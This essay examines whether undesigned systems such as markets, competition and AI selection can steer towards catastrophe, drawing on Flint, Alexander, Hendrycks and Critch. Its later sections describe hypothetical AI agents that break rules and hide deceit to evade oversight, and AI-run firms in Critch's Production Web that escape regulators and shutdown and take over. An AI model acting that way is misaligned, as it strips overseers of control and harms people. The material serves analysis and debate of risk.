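# Emergent planetary-scale optimisers: can interacting systems cause catastrophe with no designed agent behind them?

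## What it means for a system with no designer to pursue an outcome

Markets, bureaucracies, supply networks and online platforms regularly produce results that nobody in them chose. Some writers on catastrophic risk think a few of these systems also tend towards particular outcomes and return to them after interference. They think such systems could in time strip most people of power or kill them, even though no person or machine planned it. Critics reply that such systems have no goals, or that the danger comes from the people, firms and machines inside them, or that people notice the harm and stop it. The dispute draws on economics, evolutionary biology and the philosophy of mind.

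Suppose a government forbids anyone to charge more than $1 for a gallon of gasoline, when drivers would pay $3 a gallon for the amount on sale. Cowen and Tabarrok's economics textbook gives the example of a driver who wants 20 gallons and values his time at $10 an hour. At first he waits an hour, so he spends $20 in cash and $10 worth of time on fuel worth $60 to him. Other drivers see the same bargain and come earlier, and the line grows until the wait reaches four hours. The driver now spends $20 in cash and $40 worth of time, which comes to $3 a gallon despite the $1 limit. If drivers bribe the station owner instead of waiting, the bribe rises until the total is again $3 a gallon.

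When price controls on gasoline lead to a four-hour line, no driver wants the line and the station owner earns nothing from it. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) estimates that under actual gasoline price controls, competition for the cheap fuel used up 116 percent of what the controls had transferred from sellers to drivers. By that estimate, drivers as a group ended up worse off than if they had paid the uncontrolled price.

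Housing in Stockholm works in a similar way, over years instead of hours. Swedish rules keep rents there well below what tenants would pay, and applicants wait in a public queue, for nine years on average in 2023 according to Stockholm Housing Agency's *How long does it take?*. Some people bypass the queue. The Local reported on an engineer who had paid 130,000 kronor, about $17,000 at the time, under the table for a rental contract. When legislators proposed to punish the buyers of such contracts, the property researcher Fredrik Kopsch interviewed people on both sides of the trade for SNS, a Swedish research institute. SNS's *A rental market in crisis* (2019) reports that the sellers welcomed the proposal, because a buyer who has broken the law is less likely to report the deal. The interviews are evidence only of what sellers expected the law to do. The rent rules may also do some good: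 the head of the housing agency told The Local that they let nearly everyone afford to rent in the city. Still, the market looks as though it were resisting the rules, although nobody is directing it.

### Optimising systems

The definition of an optimising system in Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* can describe the pursuit of an outcome without mentioning a mind. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points (its basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of end states (its target set), even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, even if it is nudged halfway down. A heated room with a thermostat is another example. Whether the room starts at 10 degrees or 17, it ends near 20, and if someone opens a window, the boiler runs until the temperature recovers.

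Billiard balls in motion do not pursue an outcome, because shifting one a few inches changes where the balls come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not either, because although the cap keeps the water in, a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. Many institutions similarly last a long time without tending towards any particular outcome.

The gasoline market under the cap fits the definition as far as the full price goes. Send half the line home one morning and the shorter wait draws drivers back, until a gallon again costs $3 in cash and time together. Other features of such a market are harder to classify. In February 1974, with US price controls in force and the country about 9 percent short of gasoline, more than 90 percent of the stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel or had run out, while Idaho and Montana reported no trouble. Albrecht, Tabarrok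 and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, explain the patchwork with a model. When every town pays the same price, a supplier gains nothing by sending fuel where people need it most, so a one-cent difference in delivery cost can decide which towns fill up and which go dry. A small change in those costs can swap them. (The all-or-nothing result is a limiting case, they note, because contracts and stocks soften it in practice.)

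Whether that is an optimising system depends on how coarsely one describes the outcome. "Some places full, others dry" recurs whatever the small costs happen to be, but "Connecticut dry, Idaho full" depends on them. Flint allows for this, since a target set can have many members. A young tree that loses a branch still grows to full size, though its final shape changes. Anyone who says that a large social system "tends towards" something therefore has to say which description of the outcome still holds after a disturbance, and that description can be vaguer than the claim suggested.

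Flint also compares optimising systems by their degree of robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system absorbs and how large they can be. Duality is the extent to which one can point to a part that does the optimising and a part that undergoes it. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. A thermostat is a distinct device with a dial that sets its target. A tree has no separate part that does the optimising, and neither does the gasoline line. Changing the cap does not give the line a new target either. If legislators raise it from $1 to $2 and the amount on sale stays the same, the wait halves and the full price remains $3.

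To illustrate robustness, Flint imagines adding a robot to a valley with a ball in it, where the robot's goal is to get the ball down. A wall across the slope would stop a ball moved only by gravity, but the robot can lift the ball over it. Stockholm's illegal trade in contracts resembles the valley with the robot, because the people in it look for ways round each new obstacle. All of the market's ingenuity comes from its members. Much of the later argument is about whether such a system is therefore worth worrying about in its own right, or whether only its members are.

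### Agents, selection and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent is an optimising system that also represents its situation, has goals, and chooses actions because of how it expects them to affect those goals. A driver who sets an alarm for 4 a.m. to beat the line is an agent, but the line itself is not.

Selection can also make outcomes look chosen. Variants that survive or spread better than others become more common. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, though no bacterium is trying to resist. Cutting corners may spread among firms in the same way, if those that happen to do it undersell and outlast those that don't.

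The gasoline line grows without selection, because drivers respond to what they see and each weighs their own wait but ignores the delay they cause everyone who arrives later. Economists call this delay an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it.

The prisoner's dilemma arises from externalities. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves six. Confessing always shortens a suspect's own sentence, by one year if the other stays silent and by four if the other confesses. It also lengthens the other's sentence, by nine years if the other stays silent and by six if the other confesses. Two self-interested suspects therefore both confess and serve six years each, although they would have served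 only one each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

A Nash equilibrium can be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so players who start elsewhere need not move towards it. To treat a game as an optimising system, we also have to specify how the players adjust their strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, if strangers meet in pairs, never see each other again, and copy whichever strategy has earned the highest payoff, confession spreads from any start that includes a few people who confess. If the same two people meet repeatedly and remember what happened, they may be able to keep each other silent. The payoffs alone don't determine which outcome occurs, so an argument that identifies a bad equilibrium also has to show that the players' adjustments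 lead to it.

### When talk of goals is worth anything

People speak of markets and platforms as if they wanted things, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when such talk is useful. One can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics or from what its design is for. When both are too laborious, one can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its position and want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett pointed out that people already played against chess computers this way, since the programs had grown too complex even for their designers to follow. He expected the stance to work wherever natural selection has operated, because selection leaves behind creatures whose behaviour suits their needs.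 In *True Believers* (1981), he extended it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best way to ground. The stance is no use for a lectern, which behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is, because supposing so predicts nothing that one did not already know.

Successful prediction is a weak test for attributing goals to a system, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett looked for a stricter one in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. In his view, explaining behaviour by goals is justified when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and no one chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. A thermostat has only one way to keep a room warm. The price cap falls between these cases. Lines, bribes and black-market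 contracts are different mechanisms with a common result, so "the market restores the price" does unite them. But so does a plainer statement, that people who value a thing above its price will compete for it by whatever means are available, and this statement attributes goals only to the people. Researchers have since looked for formal tests of agency that would settle such cases with less reliance on judgement.

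### Three kinds of harm and three questions

Harm with no designed agent behind it can come from a cascade, a steady pressure, or a collective that has become an agent. Each needs a different remedy.

In a cascade, a failure spreads from part to part without tending towards any goal. A power line overloads and trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and those trip as well. On a cooler day the same fault might have stopped after two lines. Engineers contain cascades with circuit breakers and spare capacity.

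The drivers and the prisoners are under a steady pressure. Many people face the same incentive, so their behaviour moves in one direction and returns to it after an interruption. Removing one participant does little because the others carry on as before, so changing the behaviour requires changing the incentive. Pressures and cascades can also combine. For example, competition may reduce a power grid's spare capacity over many years, until the grid fails on a hot afternoon.

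A collective agent is different again, and people are far too quick to speak as if a group were one. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List gives the example of saying that the markets expect Apple's shares to fall. This describes an aggregate attitude, a summary of what many individuals think or how they trade, and doesn't imply that the markets are an agent. Aggregate attitudes can even be inconsistent. In one of List's examples, three people each hold consistent beliefs, yet a majority believes one claim, a majority believes another, and a majority rejects the two together. Only what List calls corporate attitudes, which a group holds as an agent in its own right, imply a group agent. A firm or a government can qualify, and it may come to pursue something that none of its founders had in mind. It can also revise its plans when someone gets in its way, so a firm may find a way around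 a rule that would relieve a pressure with no agent behind it.

Participants in the debate also conflate three questions. The first is whether undesigned systems cause harm, which hardly anyone denies. The second is whether they steer towards harm, meaning that they return to it when disturbed. The third is whether harm that arises in this way can reach catastrophe, meaning the collapse of civilisation, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or extinction.

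Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. A blackout does harm without steering, and a large enough cascade could in principle be catastrophic without steering either. The gasoline line does steer, but it is only a nuisance. It also has a stopping point, because once the wait cancels out the gain from cheap fuel, nobody has a reason to come any earlier. A pressure that ends in catastrophe would have to lack such a stopping point, or do irreversible damage before reaching it. *The ground of optimization* treats life on Earth as a system with a basin of attraction, and an existential catastrophe as life leaving that basin and being unable to return.

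### Where the idea came from

People pursuing their own interests can produce an outcome none of them intended, and it can help or harm others. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a merchant who keeps his capital at home for his own security and profit. He thereby adds to the country's wealth, "an end which was no part of his intention", as if led by an invisible hand. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the same kind of self-interested reasoning leading to harm. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Every other herdsman has the same incentive, so the herds grow until the pasture fails.

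In both stories, people's aims stay the same. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that large technical systems change them. Drawing heavily on the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, he described a "reverse adaptation" in which people set up a system to serve some end and then adjust the end to suit the system. An electricity network, for example, needs fuel, trained staff and steady demand. Its managers secure these, by lobbying and advertising if necessary, and after a while it is hard to say whether the network exists to meet the demand or the demand exists to sustain the network. Winner's complaint was that people had stopped paying attention to what they were agreeing to, not that machines have wills. Most of the ideas in Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which named the pressure of competition after a god, were already decades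 old.

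## The view that competition destroys what it does not reward

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" gave the name to whatever fills a rich civilisation with prisons and smokestacks. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, borrowed it from Ginsberg in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) to name the pressure behind outcomes that everyone hates and everyone helps to sustain. He did not believe in the god, but he thought it useful to talk about the system as an agent because doing so shows how little of an agent it is. A later paper on AI models competing for audiences was titled "Moloch's Bargain", a phrase that Language Log traced to Alexander's essay in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025).

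Alexander begins with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Each person obeys if they expect the others to obey. The arrangement can last even if everyone, including the rulers, hates it, because the others will kill whoever stops first.

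Most of the fourteen examples that follow are closer to ordinary life. A garment maker may want to pay his workers more, but rivals who pay less would undercut him. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, but once they all do, each family has the same house it would have had anyway and less time at home. One example doesn't require anyone to decide anything. Rats reach an island full of food and at first have time to make art, but they breed until the island can feed no more of them. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses slightly fewer of its young in each generation, until no artists remain.

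Alexander thinks one principle covers all of these. Competitors for some prize get a chance to do better by giving up something else they value. Those who take it get ahead, and the others have to follow or drop out. In the end, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. He calls this a multipolar trap. In ten of his examples, he thinks the competition is fierce enough to eliminate anyone who holds out. In the other four (college degrees, scientific publishing, corporate subsidies and the US Congress), it is weaker and the result is mostly waste. In these cases, a reform that nearly everybody would welcome never happens because nobody gains by going first.

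### A thousand fish farms

The clearest numerical example comes from Alexander's older essay *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted in 2017. A lake has a thousand fish farms, each with a different owner, and each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve unplugs his filter and earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. The other owners notice and start to unplug theirs.

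Let n be the number of the lake's 1,000 farms that pollute. A polluting farm earns 1,000 − n dollars and a filtering farm earns 700 − n. An owner who stops filtering goes from 700 − n to 1,000 − (n + 1), a gain of $299 however many others already pollute. The other 999 owners lose a dollar each, so the farms' total income, which is 700,000 − 700n dollars, falls by $700.

| Farms polluting (n) | A polluter earns | A filter user earns | Total income | 299n |
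|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 | 299 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 | 89,700 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 | 119,600 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 | 299,000 |

Once more than 300 farms pollute, every owner on the lake earns less than the $700 they all earned at the start, yet an owner who switches off a filter still gains $299. In Alexander's story, Steve realises this when 400 farms are polluting, and he asks the other owners to sign a pact to use their filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others start switching off their filters again.

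The last column of the table is what economists call a potential function, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in "Potential Games" (1996). A potential is a single number calculated from every player's choices. When one player alone changes their choice, the potential rises or falls by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. If self-interested players take turns improving their own position, the potential can only go up. They stop when no player can raise it by changing their own choice, which is a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential too. It is 0 when both suspects stay silent, 1 when one confesses and 5 when both do, and each increase equals the number of years the latest suspect to confess saves by doing so.

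The lake's potential rises by 299 each time an owner switches off a filter, from 0 with every filter running to 299,000 with none. Nobody receives that 299,000, and the owners together earn nothing when the potential peaks. Yet the potential predicts the outcome better than any owner's wishes do, and it makes the lake an unusually clear case of an optimising system in Alex Flint's sense. The lake ends up with a thousand polluters whatever mixture of filters and polluters it starts with. If campaigners then switched on 600 filters, the potential would fall by 179,400 and climb back as owners switched them off again.

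A potential isn't bad in itself. Drivers choosing which side of the road to keep to also have one, and it is highest when they all choose the same side and nobody crashes. The outcome at the lake is bad because its potential includes the $299 that an owner gains by unplugging but not the $999 that the others lose.

A fine of $300 a month for polluting immediately reverses the incentive to pollute the lake. Unplugging a filter now gains an owner $299 and costs $300, so the potential becomes −n, and the same self-interest that led owners to switch their filters off leads them to switch them back on. With a fine of $298, all thousand owners would still end up polluting, because unplugging would still gain each of them a dollar. If inspectors catch a polluter only half the time, the fine has to exceed $598. In Flint's terms, the lake is easy to retarget, unlike the gasoline line under a price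 cap, where the full price stayed the same when legislators raised the cap.

Many games have no potential, and an inspector with interests of her own can be enough to remove it. Suppose she would rather stay at home when the farms behave. While she visits, an owner runs his filter, so she stops visiting. He then unplugs it, and she starts visiting again. Each step benefits whoever takes it, but after four steps they are back where they began, so no quantity can rise at every step. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, split a game into component games, each with its own set of active players whose choices affect the payoffs. He proved that the whole game has a potential if and only if all the active players in each component have identical payoffs. The game between the owner and the inspector fails this test because she gains from catching him and he loses.

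The fish farms therefore show that a system can steer towards an outcome nobody wants, but not that economies in general do so. The harm on the lake is also limited, since an owner who earns nothing has lost only a business. Alexander's argument extends to the loss of everything people value only if new traps keep appearing.

### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

In his essay, Alexander gives four reasons why the traps haven't already ruined everything, but he has lasting hope only for the fourth.

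The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and breed. Alexander thinks industrial civilisation is in a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. While it lasts, people can spend effort on art or philosophy without losing everything to competitors who don't.

Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work out of his slaves, so the most profitable treatment is less cruel than the worst he could inflict. A sect that wants as many children as possible can grow only so fast, because each pregnancy takes nine months and each child has to be raised.

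The third restraint is that competitors often compete to provide what people want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Alexander credits this with much of the success of capitalist democracies, but he thinks it is fragile. If the growers find a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons coffee drinkers, and neither the drinkers nor the regulators know, competition pushes the growers to use it.

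The last is coordination, by which he means any agreement with some way of enforcing it. Governments, guilds and churches coordinate people, and so do students who shun a classmate for cheating.

He then argues that technology weakens each of these. Drugs could replace the slave's sleep, and a tracking device could replace the overseer. Minds running on computers could copy themselves in moments and would soon use up any spare hardware. A coffee-picking robot would end the plantation's need for Ethiopian workers. If machines one day do every job better and more cheaply, most people will have no labour to sell and no money to spend, so the market would have no reason to serve them. Technology's effect on coordination is mixed. The internet helps people organise, but it also helps them build markets that no government can shut down, and no coalition could enforce anything against a machine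 more powerful than all of its members.

Alexander saw two places where this could end. One is a superintelligent machine that pursues some arbitrary goal and uses up everything else for it. The other has no such ruler: copied human minds compete and edit themselves until they have discarded art, love and perhaps consciousness, because each of these costs something to keep. (His remedy, a single benevolent power over everything, is for a later section.)

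Technology creates new ways to sacrifice a value for an advantage, but it also creates new ways to avoid the sacrifice, such as the fish farmers' filter and the laboratory test that finds pesticide in coffee. We can't tell which kind will prevail by listing only the dangerous inventions. The argument from the coffee robot is much better supported, because it doesn't depend on which kind prevails. It requires only that employers stop needing people and that nobody provides for those people in some other way.

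### Selection among AI systems

The rats on the island lose their art without any rat changing its mind. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the same kind of argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in how AI develops, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

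Selection can occur outside biology wherever individuals differ, their successors inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect how widely a type spreads. Hendrycks expects all three conditions to hold among AIs. Companies will give their agents different tasks and different limits. For example, one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus a few profitable illegal ones, so on average it does better, and other firms copy it. Meanwhile, managers stop checking an agent's work after months without having to correct it, because checking costs money.

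"Selfish" here describes a trait's effects, whatever the AI feels, if it feels anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By that standard, an AI behaves selfishly when it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder for people to interpret.

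Hendrycks stresses that the effect of selection depends on the number of generations, and AI generations could be very short. Suppose one agent in a thousand bends rules when it benefits from doing so, and that such agents spread 1 percent faster than the rest in each generation. They would make up half the population after about 700 generations, which would take more than 17,000 years if each generation lasted 25 years, but less than two years if each lasted a day.

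The calculation assumes that something sorts the better agents from the worse in every generation. If a firm needs three months to learn which of its sales agents earns most, a thousand rewrites in an hour give it a thousand variants that the market has not yet tested. Fast copying speeds up selection only to the extent that results also arrive quickly.

Retention matters just as much, as an example in Alexander's essay shows. Quiverfull is a movement of American Christians who aim for very large families. Its members calculated that with eight children per couple, against two for everyone else, they could grow from 2 percent of the population to half in three generations. This assumes the children stay, but the members themselves cited a figure that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults, though they hoped to do better. At that rate, a couple with eight children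 leaves an average of 1.6 in the movement, fewer than the two parents, so the movement shrinks despite its higher birth rate.

Software is copied far more accurately than parents pass on a religion, which supports Hendrycks's argument. But a developer that discovers a bad trait can correct it in every copy at once, which no animal breeder could do. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can detect the trait. Honesty helps to sell an agent if customers can tell it from a deceitful one. Otherwise, selection works as Hendrycks fears and favours the agents that are best at hiding their deceit.

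Hendrycks also describes a hopeful scenario in which a single trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly all the world's advanced AI. Selection would have little effect because the AIs would hardly vary. He considers this scenario highly improbable, and instead proposes designing the agents' motives, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

### Why most of the predicted ruin has not happened

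In the best-known reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the logic but denies that the world meets its conditions. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he points out that Alexander's harshest conclusions hold under perfect competition, which requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full knowledge and no transport costs. Under those conditions, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a garment maker who pays a cent above the going wage goes bankrupt. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz grants that this would destroy everything of value except the thing competed for, but argues that competition must be imperfect because much of value remains.

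Mowshowitz also compared each of the fourteen examples with what actually happens. Coffee isn't routinely poisoned, most armies take a reasonable share of their countries' income, many families spend a sensible amount on housing, and farmers never completely eliminated foragers. Mowshowitz thinks people who have absorbed Alexander's essay wrongly assume that if some sacrifice would make a competitor stronger, somebody must already be making it and everyone else must follow.

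The list is impressionistic, and some items are easier to accept than others. The larger problem is that the survival of art and decent wages fits Alexander's view as well as his critics', since he wrote that people are unusually safe from the traps at present. A better test is whether the restraints have weakened as technology improved, and on population the record so far goes against him.

His rat example is a version of the English economist Thomas Malthus's argument that people multiply until food runs short. In *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus*, a 2025 blog post, the historian Bret Devereaux explains that Malthus was watching the start of a change that each society has so far gone through only once. Deaths fall first, so population grows very fast until births fall too. World population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough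 food for that many. Unlike the rats, which turn every surplus into more rats, people in rich countries have had fewer children as they became richer. Families that keep having many children could still outgrow the rest in the very long run, if enough of their children do the same.

### Norms, contracts and foresight

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (2015), José Luis Ricón objected to how the people inside the traps were portrayed. He imagines someone in the country of electric shocks telling their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. Relatives are unlikely to kill each other over that. They agree, each learns that the others agree, and they begin to talk to friends. Ricón thinks such a system could last only in sects, or under regimes like North Korea's, where control over information keeps people from seeing that anything is wrong.

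Ricón also thinks Alexander lumps together problems with different causes. One of the fourteen examples is the dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the runner-up also has to pay, so both keep raising their bids to avoid paying for nothing. Ricón attributes this escalation to ignorance, and one person can prevent it by explaining the rules beforehand. The fish farmers already understand the problem with the lake, so explaining it to them would change nothing.

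He proposes a contract for the lake in which every owner promises to run a filter. The contract takes effect only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. Each owner then earns $700 by signing and nothing by refusing. Mike could still refuse to sign unless the others paid him. If each of the other 999 gave him P dollars, he would end up with 700 + 999P dollars and they would have 700 − P each. The total would still be $700,000, and a court might have to decide whether he had any right to foul the water.

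This works by adding an enforcer, which is what Alexander said the lake needed (he suggested that Steve declare himself King of the Lake). Ricón replies that a court upholding a voluntary contract is a much smaller thing than a government. That difference matters a lot in an argument about libertarianism, but both agree that someone able to impose a fine can reverse the lake's decline.

Ricón also describes mechanisms that need no court. People usually deal with each other more than once, which can make cooperation profitable. Suppose the owners agree that if anyone unplugs their filter, they will all unplug for good. A cheat earns $999 this month and nothing afterwards, while an honest owner earns $700 every month. Honesty is more profitable as long as owners value next month's dollar at more than about 30 cents today, and most business owners value it far more highly. But if each of the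 thousand farms' filters has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down each month, and nobody can tell a breakdown from cheating, there is a 63 percent monthly chance that at least one fails and sets off the punishment. Repeated dealing therefore protects a large group much less well than a pair, unless the group can punish only the culprit.

People also care about one another, and Ricón suggests that Alexander's pessimism would disappear if he assumed people were 95 percent selfish instead of wholly selfish. In the lake example, that much concern for others isn't enough to prevent pollution. An owner who counts a dollar lost by someone else as 5 cents of his own puts the harm from unplugging his filter at about $50, while he gains $299. He would have to count each dollar as about 30 cents to keep the filter running. Shame or pride could make up the difference, since a norm that makes polluting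 feel $300 worse has the same effect as the fine.

Ricón's most general point is that people can see ahead. Evolution would not respond to an approaching asteroid, but people could notice it and act. He thinks Alexander's comparison of markets with evolution fails for this reason, because firms adapt by understanding their situation and copying what works elsewhere, as well as by going bankrupt. Foresight helps people leave a trap once they have the means to agree, but it can also lead them into one sooner, since an owner who expects the others to unplug next week has no reason to wait.

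Ricón cites studies on whether countries compete for investment by loosening their rules. He reports that the studies found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in employment protection. These results are roughly what one would expect if competition does press countries to loosen their rules but other forces often outweigh that pressure.

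### What the critics concede

Both critics make an exception for the most powerful optimisers. Mowshowitz describes people resisting the pressure each day by saying "not today", but adds that this won't work against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimisation process. Ricón thinks people are mostly safe until a hostile superintelligence or a world of copied minds arrives, and offers no solution to either.

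The exception is large, because it covers both of the endings that worried Alexander most. It also follows from the replies themselves, because market friction, shame, lawsuits and foresight all restrain competition through people who have some power over the competitors, as their customers, workers, neighbours or judges. If machines took over those roles, the fact that these restraints had worked for centuries would be weak evidence that they would keep working.

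It is less clear how much this helps the case for catastrophe without a designed agent. A superintelligence with its own goal is an agent. If one took over, competition might explain why its makers hurried, but the superintelligence would do the damage. Competition among copied minds is the better example because nobody would be in charge of it, but Ricón concedes less about it. He sees no reason why laws could not bind copied people as they bind people now. Alexander would answer that whoever copies themselves fastest would soon outnumber those who enforce the laws.

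## The view that institutions can drift from human interests whoever runs them

People could lose control of their institutions without a superintelligence taking it. Suppose machines replace managers, officials and soldiers one job at a time, because each replacement costs less or works faster. The institutions may keep running smoothly while they gradually stop serving anyone. Putting better people in charge would do little good, because a manager who resists the change loses business to one who doesn't.

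Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calls such processes robust agent-agnostic processes, or RAAPs, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the stray hurries to catch up. The people in front choose the way and the rest follow, but different people may be in front at different times. The walk is robust because it continues despite the interruption, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who plays which part.

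The gasoline line under a price cap is also a RAAP, because it would form with any drivers who wanted the fuel. A thermostat is part of an optimising system but isn't a RAAP, because the room stays warm only while that particular device works.

Critch suspects that fixing or shutting down one company's AI system might not avert a catastrophe, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. Similarly, to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave the group.

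But the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, and that would be enough to keep them on course. A process that ends somewhere nobody wants to go must be kept on course by something else, which Critch expects to be a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. He thinks competition does this in an economy. A company that automates less than its rivals falls behind, so it either copies them or shrinks.

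Some RAAPs protect people. Critch supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI. He also thinks AI researchers should learn from organisations that run dangerous technology reliably, whose safety routines don't depend on who is on shift.

### The Production Web

Critch's main example of a dangerous RAAP is a story he calls the Production Web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines fluent language with planning. Rival companies use it to build management software, which reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and settle quarrels without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors.

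The most automated firms make deals faster than anyone else, so they increasingly deal with each other. Together they come to provide materials, land, construction, power, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, until they need nothing from other firms. One of them develops engineering software that improves the management software. Within a few years, almost all the human staff have left on generous retirement packages.

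At this stage people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts can't help either, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Each firm seems to be maximising production in its industry, but its real objective lies in a huge set of numbers that were adjusted by training during the early boom and that nobody can read. Even the directors can't tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them quiet.

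By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms can defend their sites and no longer have to please anybody. The firms keep producing until they have used up or ruined the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

In Critch's second version of the story, coding software replaces the engineers first and the managers go later. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries relax these demands to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or decline. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war. In a fourth version, which takes only a year or two, automated trading organisations give away houses and broker nuclear disarmament, then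 cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

In every version, firms compete to produce more, machines replace people, and people lose control and then their lives. The ending is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether firms bypass the banks or the banks automate. Critch suggests that anyone who can easily imagine the stories probably finds the competition behind them realistic.

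But these four stories can't show that competition alone would be enough to cause catastrophe. An author can give four stories the same ending, and in all of these the machines also have objectives that nobody chose and governments act too late. Isolating competition would require a story in which every machine does exactly what its owner wants and people still die. The stories therefore don't rule out the objection from Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson that the danger lies in the agents inside such systems.

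Critch regards the two explanations as compatible, much as a chemist and a biologist can both describe the same body. In one, many agents destroy humanity together, each playing a significant part and none the main one. This suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction. In the other, pressure to produce gradually excludes people. This suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and getting firms to cooperate more with each other. Critch thinks both remedies are arguably necessary, and he admits that nobody has yet worked out what level would be tolerable in any given industry.

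Critch also applies the idea to war. Two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and each relies on a detection system to warn it. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version the weapons launch automatically, in another officers launch them under orders, and everyone dies in both. He acknowledges that this is also an accident, since better sensors would make it less likely. The steady part of the process is the habit of answering threats with threats, and the final exchange is closer to a cascade.

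### Why Critch does not call these processes agents

Critch declines to treat RAAPs as agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to anyway, he offers an informal definition. A process that runs on several agents would itself count as an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them.

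The walk to the restaurant arguably meets that definition, because it includes only some of what each walker does and continues if one of them gets lost. Yet calling the group an extra agent adds nothing to what we already know about the friends. The definition also doesn't require the process to represent its situation or choose actions for their expected effects.

If a legislature announces a tax on automation for next year, competition between firms can't prepare for it, though each firm's managers or software can. Critch advises looking for control loops beyond the people, companies and machines that usually appear in stories about the future. People can act on a loop by changing incentives, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

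### An economy without customers

Scott Alexander had described a similar economy five years earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone who deals with it wants something else.

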